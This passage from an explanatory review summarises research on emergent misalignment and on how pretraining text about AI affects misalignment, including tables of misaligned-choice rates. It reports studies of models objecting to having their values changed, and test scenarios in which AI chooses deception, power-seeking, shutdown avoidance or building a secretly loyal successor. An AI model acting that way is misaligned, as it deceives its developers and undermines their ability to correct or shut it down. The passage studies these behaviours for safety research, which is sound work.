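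It's unclear how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models and found it consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion weights. Models usually learned the narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. By contrast, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes. It also cites a finding that rescoring the same answers with a different judge or threshold substantially changes the measured rate, which may explain part of the disagreement.

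*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also found a correlation of 0.67 between a model's size and how misaligned it became. The larger models changed more, even though Mazeika and colleagues had found that larger models object more to having their values changed. The studies used different models and measures, and no model could influence its fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't refute the argument for goal protection. It does show that a model can object to a change without being able to prevent it.

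Emergent misalignment therefore counts against one kind of persistence and in favour of another. The good behaviour that developers train into a model can give way quickly, so it isn't locked in. But what replaces it seems to come from pretraining, and may be hard to remove because later training had covered it up without erasing it. (Subliminal learning also suggests that a model's origin affects what later data does to it.)

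### Text about AI in the training data

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the influence of pretraining more directly. It compared four language models, each with 6.9 billion weights, that were trained on different text about AI. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two learned from ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's synthetic documents showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed them behaving well.

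The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned action to choose from. For example, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, which came from articles. The other 1,503 came from textbooks, and the researchers wrote no documents for them. Before any further training, the models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

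| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over to questions the documents didn't cover, while the bad examples had a small effect that didn't carry over. With only one model for each kind of text, a difference as small as 45% versus 51% might also be due to the random seed.

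All four models then received the same further training, on 2.15 million conversations followed by 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained with text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. A test of path dependence needs this kind of comparison, and here the effect of different pretraining lasted through identical later training.

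The model that had read about badly behaved AI started out worse, but after the same further training it was less misaligned than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen a lot of bad behaviour may represent it more clearly, making it easier for later training to target. They also report that adding such documents in other ways produced a lasting increase in misalignment. So the effect of a starting condition can persist, fade or reverse, depending on the condition and how training introduced it.

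Adding the good examples only in the last 10% of pretraining gave most of the benefit, so the lasting effect didn't depend on the model seeing them first. This is evidence that data influence a model, but not that early data have a special influence because later learning builds on them.

The later training also did little to target this difference. Its safety examples were mostly about refusing dangerous or toxic requests, whereas the test questions were about deception, seeking power and avoiding shutdown. Further training aimed at those behaviours might have closed the gap. The test measured which of two written options a model predicts an AI assistant would choose, and a model could learn to predict those choices without sharing the assistant's goals when it acts on its own.
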